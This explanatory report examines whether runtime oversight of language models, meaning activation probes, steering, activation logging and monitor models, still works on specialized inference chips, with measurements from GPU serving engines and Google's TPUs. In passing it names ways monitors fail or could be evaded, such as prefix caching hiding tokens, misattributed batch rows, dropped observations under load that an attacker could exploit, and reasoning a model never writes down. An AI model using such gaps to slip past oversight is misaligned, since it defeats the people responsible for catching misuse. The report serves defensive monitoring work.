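# Whether runtime oversight tools survive the move to specialized inference hardware

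## What runtime oversight reads, and where a model's internal state sits on a chip

Runtime oversight means monitoring and controlling an AI model while people are using it. For a large language model, which continues text one small piece at a time, this involves watching for requests to build malware, signs of deception and other behaviour the developer wants to stop, and intervening when they appear. Some tools use only the model's input and output text, while others use the numbers the model computes in between.

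Running a trained model is called inference. Most of the tools that use those internal numbers were developed on graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose parallel processors that let software access almost any intermediate value. A growing share of inference now runs on inference ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips designed mainly to run trained models. Some of them are freely programmable, and some can run only a single model. No published study appears to test the oversight tools across these kinds of chip. For some chips, a deployed system shows whether the tools work, but for others the answer has to be deduced from the vendor's description of the design alone.

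### One token through a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the usual form as a stack of identical layers, each of which pairs an attention block with a feed-forward network. Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. It has 40 layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 5,120 numbers, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*.

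The computation begins with a lookup. The token's number selects one row of a table, the embedding, and that row is a vector of 5,120 numbers. It becomes the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum, one vector per token, to which every layer adds its result. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes:

m = h + Attention(norm(h))

h′ = m + FeedForward(norm(m))

Here "norm" rescales the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward network works on this token's vector alone. The next layer starts from h′. After the fortieth layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get 32,000 scores, then converts them into probabilities. The serving software draws one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

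An activation is any intermediate vector of numbers that the model computes for a token along this path. The residual stream is a natural place to look for information about what the model is doing, because it contains everything one layer passes to the next for that token.

Attention needs something from every earlier token, and recomputing all of them at each step would be very wasteful. Each layer therefore computes two further vectors per token, a key and a value, and the serving software keeps them in a store known as the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

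2 × (bytes per number) × (size of each attention head) × (number of key-value heads) × (layers) × (tokens)

At 16-bit precision, Llama 2 13B needs 6.7 GB of cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of the 26 GB its weights occupy.

The cache divides inference into two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the known text in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it generates new tokens one at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic speed often limits prefill, while memory limits decode because each step fetches a lot of data for little computation. They also note that the two phases often run on different servers. When they do, a tool that needs activations from both the prompt and the answer must have access to both groups of servers.

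A server processes many users' tokens in one step to get more use out of each weight it fetches, so the activations at a given layer form a matrix whose rows belong to different users. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that runs probes inside live serving software and maps those rows back to the right request and token position. The serving software keeps the KV cache for as long as the request needs it, but soon reuses the memory that held the residual stream. A tool therefore has to read each residual stream vector when it is computed, or someone has to recompute it later.

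### The five tools

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score, such as the likelihood of misuse. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector h by a learned vector w, adds a constant and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The technique began as a diagnostic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016 on what information a simple linear classifier could recover from a frozen model's internal states. Researchers later turned it into a safety monitor, and some now use probes that combine vectors from many tokens. Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations. A linear probe on Llama 2 13B needs about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 26 billion for the model itself. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection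 of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that this lets a probe score each token as the model produces it and raise an alarm before a harmful answer is finished. A probe needs one or more whole vectors as input, but only one number has to leave the chip. The operator can run the probe inline, which in Khatri's design lets it abort the request before the next token, or asynchronously, which adds no delay but may raise the alarm a little late.

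A steering vector is a fixed vector added to activations during inference to change the model's behaviour, for example to make refusal more likely. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Steering therefore needs write access, and it can't run asynchronously because the altered value must replace the original before the next layer starts. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an early tool at Anthropic that offered reading and writing through the same interface. Researchers attached a function to a named point in the model, and any new values the function returned replaced the old ones. A steering vector that is always on has the same effect as a constant term in the layer's output, so whoever prepares the model's weights could build it in beforehand. That doesn't work for a vector the operator wants to switch on for one suspicious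 request.

Activation logging means storing activations outside the chip for later analysis. It is useful when nobody yet knows what to look for, since a probe trained next month can run on vectors saved today, but it produces a lot of data. In Llama 2 13B, one residual stream vector takes about 10 kilobytes, so saving one per layer takes about 410 kilobytes per token, while the token's ID fits in two bytes. An 8,192-token conversation comes to 3.4 GB. Data centres already move data on this scale when prefill and decode run on separate machines, because the KV cache has to travel between them, and in this model the cache is twice as large as the log would be. Newer models have much smaller caches, so the comparison is less reassuring for them. The cache also crosses a fast link only once and is discarded after use, while a log has to be stored. Elhage and colleagues saved only the activations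 that a researcher asked for, and let researchers reduce them to a summary on the server before sending anything back.

A monitor model, also called a trusted monitor, is a separate model, often smaller and more trusted, that reads another model's text and flags problems. It needs only the prompt and output, not the first model's internal state, so it can run on a different chip, in a different building or at a different company. However, it requires a second round of inference. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations using far less compute than monitor models.

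In chain-of-thought inspection, people or a monitor model read the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models write a lot of this text, and it leaves the chip as ordinary tokens, so the hardware doesn't affect whether it is available. Inspection works only if the operator keeps the reasoning and shows it to whoever is checking, and if the model reasons in words. It would miss a harmful plan that a model reached without writing it down.

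### Memory, links and fused operations

Whether software can read an activation depends on where the chip stores it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a large set of stacked memory chips beside the processor. SRAM is smaller, much faster memory on the processor itself. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes one of Google's 2026 inference chips, which has 288 GB of HBM and 384 MB of SRAM, a ratio of 750 to 1. Its links to neighbouring chips carry 19.2 terabits per second.

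The links matter because large models do not fit on one chip. Engineers split the weights across several chips, which exchange partial results during computation. With some ways of splitting a layer, the complete residual stream vector exists only after the exchange, so a probe attached just before the exchange would get only a fragment. The tool that Elhage and colleagues built handled this by gathering pieces from different machines before returning them.

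In the textbook version of inference, every large multiplication reads its inputs from HBM, does the arithmetic and writes the result back. A value is "materialized" when the chip writes it to memory where software can read it. Patel and Singh put the energy for one access to off-chip memory at roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. To save energy, engineers fuse operations. They write one program that carries out several steps in a row and keeps the intermediate values on the processor, where the next step uses them immediately.

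Attention is the standard example. To process 8,192 tokens, each attention head compares every token with every other, which produces a table of 67 million scores. FlashAttention, a fused method, computes the scores in small tiles and discards each tile after using it, so it never writes the full table to HBM.

Yu and colleagues tested how this affects observation by placing reading points throughout Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, running on a GPU under the serving program vLLM. The value has to be in HBM at each reading point, so the compiler can no longer optimize across that point. Most of the points left the model's output bit-for-bit identical, but reading the query and key vectors inside attention changed it slightly at 16-bit precision. The residual stream, which matters most for probes, was available, but the attention scores could not be read without rewriting the fused program.

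That result holds for a GPU with ordinary serving software. A chip that moves less data through HBM may keep the residual stream in SRAM from the first layer to the last, or pass it directly from one circuit to the next. The residual stream still counts as materialized in SRAM if software can read that memory, but not when it exists only on a wire between two circuits.

### Why inference is moving to other chips

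The pressure to move to specialized hardware comes from decode, when a GPU's arithmetic units sit largely idle while it fetches weights and cache for each new token. Every fetch takes time and electricity. Chips built around that problem can produce more tokens from the same power supply. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives this as the reason for OpenAI's choices, because data-centre power limits the company more than budget or floor space. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, on three openly available models, the company's first inference chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt than Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. OpenAI planned to begin deploying the chip by the end of 2026. Google is much further along. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates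 that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly in chips of its own design. But Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of revenue from AI accelerators, and Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as reaching deeper into inference.

### Hardware in order of fixedness

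Patel and Singh arrange accelerators along a spectrum that trades programmability against efficiency. For oversight, it is more useful to order them by how much can still be changed after the chip leaves the factory.

GPUs are among the most flexible inference chips because they run arbitrary programs. An engineer who wants to read a new value can usually add the instruction within hours.

The next category is programmable ASICs, which include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Jalapeño. They support a narrower range of operations than a GPU and have less mature software, but engineers still write the programs that run on them. OpenAI notes that each new family of models needs new programs and tuning on its chip. This takes extra work, but it also gives whoever writes the programs a chance to include a probe.

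On a compiler-scheduled chip, software plans every operation and every movement of data before the model starts. Groq's processor is the main example. The chip does no scheduling during the run, so its timing is exactly predictable. An engineer can presumably still add a point where the model's internal state is read, but only by recompiling the model with that step included.

An architecture-specific chip has the transformer's structure built into its circuits. The operator can run different transformers on it by loading different weights, but the chip's designer largely decides how data moves from one step to the next. If the designer left no way to read the residual stream, software may be unable to add one later.

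A model-specific chip is the most specialized kind, with one model's weights fixed in the silicon. Building a steering vector into the weights is a shortcut for applying an always-on correction, but on this chip it would have to be done before manufacture.

The order is a guide to how hard it is to add a tool later, not to how much an operator can see. A designer could give a completely fixed chip an output for the residual stream, and many people use GPUs through services that show them only text. The order also doesn't track the type of memory, since a chip can hold everything in SRAM and still be freely programmable.

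### Four conditions for access

For a tool that works on activations, four tests decide the matter on any chip:

1. The value is materialized.
2. The operator's software can reach it.
3. Reading it is affordable.
4. The operator can change it.

The first two overlap on programmable hardware. If an engineer can rewrite a fused program, they can put the probe inside it, and the value doesn't have to reach HBM. This isn't possible on a chip with fixed circuits.

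Whether a runtime check is practical depends on the memory, bandwidth and time available, and faster chips leave less time. In OpenAI's tests on its GPT-OSS 120B model, the minimum interval between tokens fell from 1.87 milliseconds on Nvidia's GB200 to 0.69 on Jalapeño. If an inline check delayed each token by 0.1 milliseconds, the delay would equal about 5% of the interval on GB200 and about 14% on Jalapeño.

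The tools differ in which tests they must pass. The last column gives the data that leaves the chip for each token in Llama 2 13B.

| Tool | Conditions it needs | Data leaving the chip per token |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1, 2, 3 | One score, a few bytes |
| Steering vector | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
| Activation logging | 1, 2, 3 | 10 kilobytes for one layer, 410 for all 40 |
| Monitor model | None | The token itself, 2 bytes |
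| Chain-of-thought inspection | None | The token itself, 2 bytes |

A test may fail because the value never reaches readable memory or because the chip has no path to send it off the chip. These are physical limits that only a new chip can fix. OpenAI took nine months to go from the initial design of Jalapeño to the finished plans it sent for manufacture, which the company considers fast.

A software limit is easier to remove. In this case, the hardware could deliver the value, but the compiler or the serving program provides no way to request it. The attention scores in the test by Yu and colleagues are an example. Yu and colleagues also complain more generally that tools built on a serving program's own interface can read only what that program exposes. An engineer with the source code can add a way to read the value, but a customer with a closed compiler has to ask the vendor to add it.

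The limit can also be contractual, so one operator may be able to probe a model while another using the same model on the same chip cannot. A company that builds a product on a model it reaches through a cloud service only sends and receives text. It can't run its own probes, even if the hardware passes all four tests and the provider probes every token. Renting the machine can give a company more access. Vahdat says that Google's newest chips come with bare-metal access, which means customers get the hardware directly, without a virtualization layer.

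The three kinds of limit can look the same from outside. If a vendor offers only a text service and publishes nothing about its chip's intermediate values, the hardware may be unable to export them, the compiler may not yet support doing so, or the vendor may not want to sell the feature.

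## Reading activations on GPUs: what it costs on general-purpose hardware

On a GPU, software can read the residual stream from memory, send it elsewhere and change it, so the hardware passes all four tests for access. The obstacle is the serving software. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving engines, get much of their speed from optimizations that prevent ordinary monitoring code from accessing activations. Measured overheads range from under 1% to more than 800%, depending mainly on how many activations the operator reads and by what method.

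### How serving software gets in the way

Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a Python function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point. Hooks work well for one prompt at a time on a research machine but less well inside a serving engine.

Fused operations account for some of the difficulty of reading activations. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* describes an optimization for models split across several GPUs. A single kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) exchanges the partial results, adds the residual, normalizes the sum and sometimes converts it to lower precision. Modular's *allreduce_residual_rmsnorm* documents a similar kernel in which the data stays in the processor's registers between the exchange and the normalization. An engineer who wants the value between those two steps has to find it elsewhere in the layer or rewrite the kernel.

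CUDA graphs are a bigger obstacle. Generating one token takes a long sequence of kernels, and launching each one from the CPU takes noticeable time. With a CUDA graph, the engine records the sequence once and the GPU replays it with little CPU involvement. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports that recording the whole computation made prompt processing 1.93 times faster for GPT-OSS 120B, with one request at a time. The vLLM developers explain that a graph can contain only GPU operations and needs its inputs at fixed memory addresses. Python doesn't run during a replay, so an ordinary hook inside the recorded region doesn't fire.

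The simplest way to make ordinary hooks work is to turn the graphs off, which is why these hooks slow inference so much. *ProbeX*, an open-source project on probing live models, reports that this increased the time per generated token by 194% in vLLM and 76% in SGLang when handling one request at a time. vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in for probes and steering, also slows inference this way because it relies on ordinary hooks. ProbeX eliminated nearly all of the extra time by writing the copying step as a GPU operation and recording it inside the graph.

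SGLang now lets engineers mark places where the recording stops, ordinary Python runs, and the recording resumes. With these breaks, prompt processing was still 1.70 times faster than without graphs in the same test. LMSYS built them for operations that a graph can't record, but they would presumably work for a probe too.

Under continuous batching, a monitor can also read the right layer but attribute the result to the wrong user, because the rows of the shared matrix are reassigned as requests finish and new ones arrive. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, present LMSM, a framework that runs probes inside vLLM and blocks responses the probes flag. To test the effect of misattribution, they tied the monitor's memory to the row instead of the request and stopped clearing it when a new request arrived. The probes and thresholds stayed the same, but 904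 of 1,704 decisions changed. The system released 878 responses to harmful requests that it had previously refused.

Even with correct bookkeeping, the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues submitted each prompt twice, the two copies received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the policy and settings. vLLM has a mode that removes this effect but runs somewhat slower.

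Prefix caching can hide tokens from a monitor. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so the engine keeps the KV cache for that text and skips the computation next time. The skipped tokens then produce no new activations for the monitor to read. In the ProbeX developers' tests, a probe on the last token of the prompt still worked because the engine always recomputes that token. Monitors that read earlier tokens missed 94.4% of them on a workload with shared beginnings. Forcing the engine to recompute everything restored the coverage but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

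### DMI-Lib: copy first, export later

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, published in May 2026, to extract activations while leaving the engine's optimizations on. It separates copying a value, which is quick, from the slow step of moving it off the GPU.

The first step is a hook that runs entirely on the GPU. An engineer adds two lines to the model's code where the activation should be read. When the computation reaches them, a small kernel copies the activation into reserved GPU memory, and the model continues without waiting for the CPU. The copy is an ordinary GPU operation, so the CUDA graph records and replays it with the model's other operations.

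The reserved area is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the GPU fills from start to end and then starts again, reusing space the CPU has emptied. For each copy, the GPU also writes a short record of its position and length to memory that the CPU can check with little overhead. Before the step begins, the CPU prepares a separate queue listing the request and tokens each copy will belong to. After the step, it matches the queue with the records, so the GPU doesn't have to track requests or tokens.

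Export happens in the background. A CPU thread watches for new notes, groups several copies into one transfer and moves them over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the server. Other threads split the data by request and write it to a database. By then the GPU is usually working on later tokens.

This arrangement works only while the CPU empties the buffer as fast as the GPU fills it. If the CPU falls behind, the model waits for room when the operator has set the completeness policy. Under the best-effort policy, the model keeps running and DMI-Lib drops observations from some requests. It can drop those from the newest requests or give priority to requests that match a pattern the operator has chosen. Both policies are awkward for safety monitoring, because waiting lets heavy traffic slow the whole service and dropping leaves some conversations unobserved. An attacker who knew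 that observations from the newest requests were dropped first might flood the system before sending a harmful request.

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, using three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and prompts from two collections of chatbot conversations. They first ran 500 requests offline, as a fixed set with no users waiting. With seven hooks in every layer, DMI-Lib increased the running time by 0.4% to 6.8%, with an average of 3.6%. Ordinary PyTorch hooks increased it by 34% to 60% in the same test. Splitting a model across two or four GPUs made little difference; the overhead was 1.7% to 3.3%. Each GPU exports its own labelled fragments, which the analyst joins later.

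In the online serving test, requests arrived at vLLM at random intervals, and the residual stream was extracted after every layer. The overhead averaged about 6% at moderate load. For Llama 3.1 8B, the time per token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Other tools did much worse in this test. With vLLM-Hook, a plug-in from IBM Research, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds even at one request per second, compared with 12 to 34 without monitoring. Each later token took five to eight times as long. The debug interface of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference engine, roughly doubled the time per token. Both tools paused inference while they transferred each activation to the CPU, and vLLM-Hook also prevented CUDA graph replay.

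The result for vLLM-Hook is now out of date. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a November version that records both capture and steering inside the CUDA graphs by default. They call the remaining overhead small but give no figure. The original comparison still shows how much the method matters on identical hardware. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues removed the ring buffer from their own tool, the overhead during decode on a small model rose from 5% to 64%.

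The low figures depend on reading a limited set of values. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 available hooks in a test of prefill alone, the phase that produces activations fastest, the overhead jumped to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown, because the GPU kept producing data faster than PCIe could transfer it. Dropping observations from some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%, which is still too much for most services.

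Much of that data presumably came from attention scores. To read them, the team had to replace fused attention with a slower version that stores the full score matrices in memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, so for a prompt of 8,192 tokens, these matrices would take 137 GB at 16-bit precision. The residual stream after every layer would take 2.1 GB in total.

A monitor that needs only a few heads can avoid the full tables. Ko and colleagues save the query and key vectors for selected heads and recompute the scores afterwards. They use this to run Attention Tracker, a method for detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) by measuring how much certain heads attend to the original instructions.

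DMI-Lib is still a research preview and supports only three model families, according to the project's page, *DMI*. The measurements show that low-overhead export is possible on a GPU, but they come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Running a probe during generation

An operator who wants only a probe's output does not need to export activations, but still has to decide where the probe runs and whether the model waits for the result.

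Khatri's Undercurrent, released in November 2026, runs probes on the CPU. The operator can set a time limit for an inline probe and choose whether the request stops or continues if the probe exceeds it. Asynchronous probes take their activations from a queue. To test what happens when such a probe is too slow, Khatri added a delay of 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice the time the model took per token. When the queue dropped activations, generation kept its normal speed but the probe received only about half of them. When the queue kept every activation, throughput fell by 53%.

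Khatri also describes an error that could make a monitor useless without anyone noticing. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, each layer returns two vectors, the feed-forward network's output and the residual stream before that output is added. The fused normalization in the next layer then adds them. A naive hook takes only the first vector. It has the right length, so the probe still returns a score, but the probe was trained on a different quantity. Undercurrent adds the two vectors itself and stops with an error if a layer returns anything unexpected. Before each release, Khatri compares the captured values with those from a simpler implementation of the same model. They must agree to within one part in a thousand, whereas the wrong vector would produce an error about as large as the value itself.

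Stopping a request also takes time. An inline probe can act before the next token only in a simple setup that handles one request at a time. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so it generates at least one more token, and sometimes a few under heavy load. Making vLLM wait for the probe's result delays every other request in the batch. The extra tokens matter little if the operator holds text back until the check is complete, but a service that streams each token immediately can't take back what it has already sent.

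Khatri gives no overhead figures for GPUs. The published measurements come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, running on a laptop CPU. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a step that took about 47 milliseconds. If they took equally long beside Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, where Yu and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per token, they would add about 18%. Copying the activations to the CPU would add more time, as would running vLLM without CUDA graphs, which Undercurrent requires.

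LMSM avoids most of this overhead by running the probe on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues record the capture step inside the CUDA graph, and a second kernel scores the activations before the model picks its next token. On an H100, vLLM kept at least 96% of its normal throughput, compared with 35% to 49% when a Python hook applied the same policy. It kept 17% to 22% when the CPU, instead of the GPU, evaluated learned features of the activations. The relative slowdown shrinks as models grow, because the probe's work stays nearly constant. With models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, vLLM kept about 99% of its throughput.

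On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, these probes cut the share that succeeded from 39.4% to 3.3%. Wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues then compared them with Llama Guard 3, a monitor model that reads the finished response. The probes let through about half as much harmful content and added 3.7% to the running time, compared with 9.6% for Llama Guard 3, but they refused more harmless prompts. Using both let through less harmful content than using either alone.

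The framework doesn't support two techniques that matter for large deployments: splitting a model across GPUs, which the largest models need, and speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. Zhang and colleagues also leave open how well the probes would resist prompts designed to evade them.

### How much data a log produces

An activation log has to leave the GPU, so its cost depends mostly on its size. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the residual stream vector after each one contains 4,096 numbers of two bytes. One token therefore produces

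32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

or about 262 kB. A server that processes 10,000 tokens a second would produce 2.6 GB every second and 226 TB a day. A four-byte probe score for each token would come to only 40 kB a second, about 65,000 times less.

| What the server exports | Per token | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all 32 layers | 262 kB | 2.6 GB | 226 TB |
| Residual stream, 4 layers | 33 kB | 328 MB | 28 TB |
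| Residual stream, 1 layer | 8.2 kB | 82 MB | 7.1 TB |
| 1 layer for 1% of tokens | 82 bytes on average | 0.8 MB | 71 GB |
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 40 kB | 3.5 GB |

Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* reports a figure that matches this arithmetic: for Qwen3-8B, whose vectors are the same size, the hidden states from four layers take 268 MB for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens.

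The PCIe link can carry even the full log. An H100 has a PCIe 5.0 connection with a nominal capacity of about 64 GB a second in each direction, so 2.6 GB a second would use about 4% of it. Long prompts can raise the rate considerably, since prefill handles tokens much faster than decode. The link may also have to carry KV cache data between servers, and DMI includes a mechanism that gives this traffic priority over the export of activations. The link would be too slow for attention scores. Transferring the 137 GB for a single 8,192-token prompt would take more than two seconds, while a server running at 10,000 tokens a second would process that prompt in less than one.

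Storage is therefore the tighter limit for the residual stream. Writing to disk needn't slow the model much, at least at low volume. When Yu and colleagues sent DMI-Lib's output to a database on disk, a run processing about 1,000 tokens a second took 402.7 seconds, compared with 384.1 without the database. But they didn't have to keep the data. An operator with a thousand servers like the one in the example would accumulate 226 petabytes a day.

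Operators don't need to save all the activations. Saving one layer cuts the volume by a factor of 32 and may be enough to train new probes, since many probes read a single layer, but the operator must choose that layer in advance. Operators can also save activations for only certain tokens. IBM's *vLLM Hook* has a mode that captures only the last token of each prompt, so the amount of data no longer grows with the prompt's length.

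Sampling conversations saves even more, but a random 1% sample will usually miss a rare attack. It would make more sense to run a lightweight probe on every token and save the activations only when the score is high. The probe needs some tokens before it can flag a conversation, so the system would have to buffer recent activations or recompute them later. This method would also miss any kind of misuse the probe can't detect, so it would help to save a small random sample as well as the flagged conversations.

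Compression helps less than selection. Storing each number in one byte would halve the volume, but the operator would need to check that probes still work on the rounded values. The closest evidence comes from ProbeX, which reduced the precision of the models themselves. Standard 8-bit and 4-bit methods left its probes intact, but a crude 4-bit method badly damaged one of them.

Logs also create a privacy risk that the table doesn't include. Activations derive from what users typed, so Khatri recommends keeping them only as long as necessary. Undercurrent's own logs record the shape of each activation instead of its contents.

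### Capture and steering on a trillion-parameter model

The largest published example comes from Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpreting the internal workings of models. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire collected them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts.

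The model runs across eight GPUs, so the engineers read the residual stream at a point where the GPUs had already combined their partial results. The rest of the method resembles DMI-Lib's. The GPU copies each activation to a buffer in its own memory, one CPU thread moves it off the GPU, and a second thread sorts it, compresses it and writes it to disk.

With this system, a server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second. The team collected one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. These took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kB per token. One server would need about 60 hours to process that many tokens, and ten would need about six hours. Logging all 32 layers of the much smaller Llama model would produce nearly seven times as much data in a day.

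Goodfire's engineers made the task easier by feeding the model existing text. This required only prefill, where CUDA graphs matter less, so they left the graphs off. Their speed is therefore little evidence of the overhead of capturing activations while the model writes answers for users.

Goodfire then steered the model by turning features up or down while it wrote its chain of thought. Steering runs on the same modified serving engine, but Goodfire hasn't described how it works or how much overhead it adds. This shows that an operator with full control of the software can both read and change the internal state of a trillion-parameter model on GPUs.

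Ko and colleagues offer a steering plug-in for vLLM that lets the operator choose the layers, vector and strength for each request. Zhang and colleagues warn that steering may hide the evidence a probe relies on, because it changes the activations the probe reads. They suggest that an operator who uses both should specify which values the probe reads, for example those captured before steering takes effect.

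### Speculative decoding needs the same vectors

Few customers choose a serving engine because it supports probes, so safety alone gives its makers little reason to expose activations. Speculative decoding gives them a commercial reason. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, the large model checks them in parallel, and the engine keeps those that pass. Checking several tokens at once takes little longer than generating one, because decode spends so much of its time fetching weights. Schmitt-Ulms puts the maximum speed at two to five times normal, depending on the method.

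The draft model predicts better if it has access to what the large model has already computed. In EAGLE-3, a leading method, the draft model takes hidden states from three layers of the large model (vLLM, 2025). Hidden states are the residual stream vectors that probes read. An engine that supports EAGLE-3 must therefore pass these vectors from the large model to the draft model during normal operation. Developers also need large collections of these vectors to train each new draft model.

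vLLM has turned this requirement into a general tool for saving activations. Schmitt-Ulms describes how it works. The operator sets up a dummy draft model that predicts nothing and simply stores the hidden states it receives in its own KV cache. vLLM already has software for exporting KV caches, so the same software can write the activations to disk. The design also works with prefix caching, because the engine keeps the hidden states of shared text in the same way as its keys and values.

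The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction saved only the prompt's activations and delayed inference while writing them. The current manual, *Hidden State Extraction*, describes an option to save the answer's activations too, and disk writes can now run in the background. The manual also lists offline analysis of a model's internals as an intended use. To use the feature, operators have to turn off the splitting of long prompts into chunks.

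vLLM's built-in extraction is convenient, but it slows inference. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares it with DMI-Lib on an older Nvidia GPU, the A100. The built-in method reduced prefill throughput by 20% to 42%, while DMI-Lib reduced it by 2% to 14% and captured about 13 times as much data. DMI-Lib's developers ran this comparison themselves, but IBM also reports that the built-in method takes GPU memory away from the KV cache. Since the dummy takes the place of a draft model, an operator probably can't combine the built-in method with real speculative decoding, and would lose that speed-up too.

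Commercial interest in these methods is strong. *Speeding up LLM inference with P-EAGLE in vLLM Speculators* (Zhao, Flynn and colleagues, 2026) presents Amazon's successor to EAGLE-3, with open-source software that includes a step for extracting hidden states. vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026) announces a ready-made draft model for Kimi K2.6. The update also removes fixed assumptions about which hidden states the engine supplies.

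Makers of specialized chips have the same incentive because they compete on speed. A chip that runs EAGLE-3 must make hidden states from a few layers available to a second model, which would meet the first test for access and possibly the second. But the chip needn't export those states or allow anyone to change them, and the vendor could keep the whole transfer inside its own closed software.

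## Gemini on Google's TPUs: activation probes already running on a specialized chip

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is an ASIC, and it almost certainly runs activation probes on real users' requests today. Google serves its Gemini models on TPUs and has put probes that detect cyberattack requests into the public versions of Gemini. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that operators lose access to a model's internal state when they leave GPUs.

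### What Google has published about the hardware

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind, reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini". The paper mentions TPUs only in connection with the research, which used TPU machines to save activations to disk and small TPU setups to train the probes. It doesn't name the chips behind the production service, and no Google document states outright that a probe runs on a TPU in production.

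Google's hardware announcements fill most of that gap. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, lists "training and serving our own Gemini models" among the uses of TPUs. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* calls the chips the engine behind Gemini. Outside analysts Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) write in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that every generation of Gemini runs on TPUs. Google may use other chips too, since Google Cloud offers Nvidia GPUs on the platform that powers Gemini. But the conclusion that the probes run on TPUs would be wrong only if Google confined them to a minority of traffic served by GPUs, and nothing suggests that it does.

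The evidence is thinner for the current generation. In April 2026, Vahdat announced the TPU 8i, which Google designed mainly for inference, alongside a separate chip for training. Google DeepMind helped design the TPU 8i, and Google sized its SRAM for the KV caches of large reasoning models. The announcement describes the chip as co-designed for Gemini, but Google hasn't said outright that Gemini already runs on it. The probe paper came out three months before the announcement, so its probes presumably started running on an older TPU.

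The probes should be able to move to the TPU 8i. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) says that code written for the previous generation also runs on the eighth. The TPU 8i is specialized in its balance of memory, arithmetic and network links, but engineers can still program it freely, including at a low level in Pallas, a Python-based language.

### How a probe becomes part of the program

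A TPU has one unit for large matrix multiplications and another for vector operations such as normalization, and a probe needs only these two. A TPU differs from a GPU in how instructions reach the units.

Engineers usually write a model for TPUs as a Python function in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* explains that when the function first runs, JAX runs the Python code with placeholders instead of real numbers and records the operations. JAX then turns the recording into a graph in a standard format, and a compiler called XLA translates and optimizes the graph, as JAX's *How To Scale Your Model* describes. XLA fuses operations, sets their order and assigns memory to each value. Mandalapu's *Decoding the JAX AI Stack* lists its final output as VLIW bundles, which are wide instructions that each start several operations at once.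 JAX stores the finished program and reuses it for later calls.

PyTorch models reach the same compiler by a different route. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, every method of serving a model on TPUs ends in XLA.

To add a probe, an engineer changes the function before JAX records it. Suppose the model has 40 layers and the probe reads the residual stream after layer 20. At that point in the code, the stream is an ordinary variable. The engineer adds a few lines that compute a score from it, then makes the function return the score along with the usual output, because an optimizing compiler removes calculations whose results nothing uses. XLA compiles the probe as a few more operations in a graph that already contains thousands.

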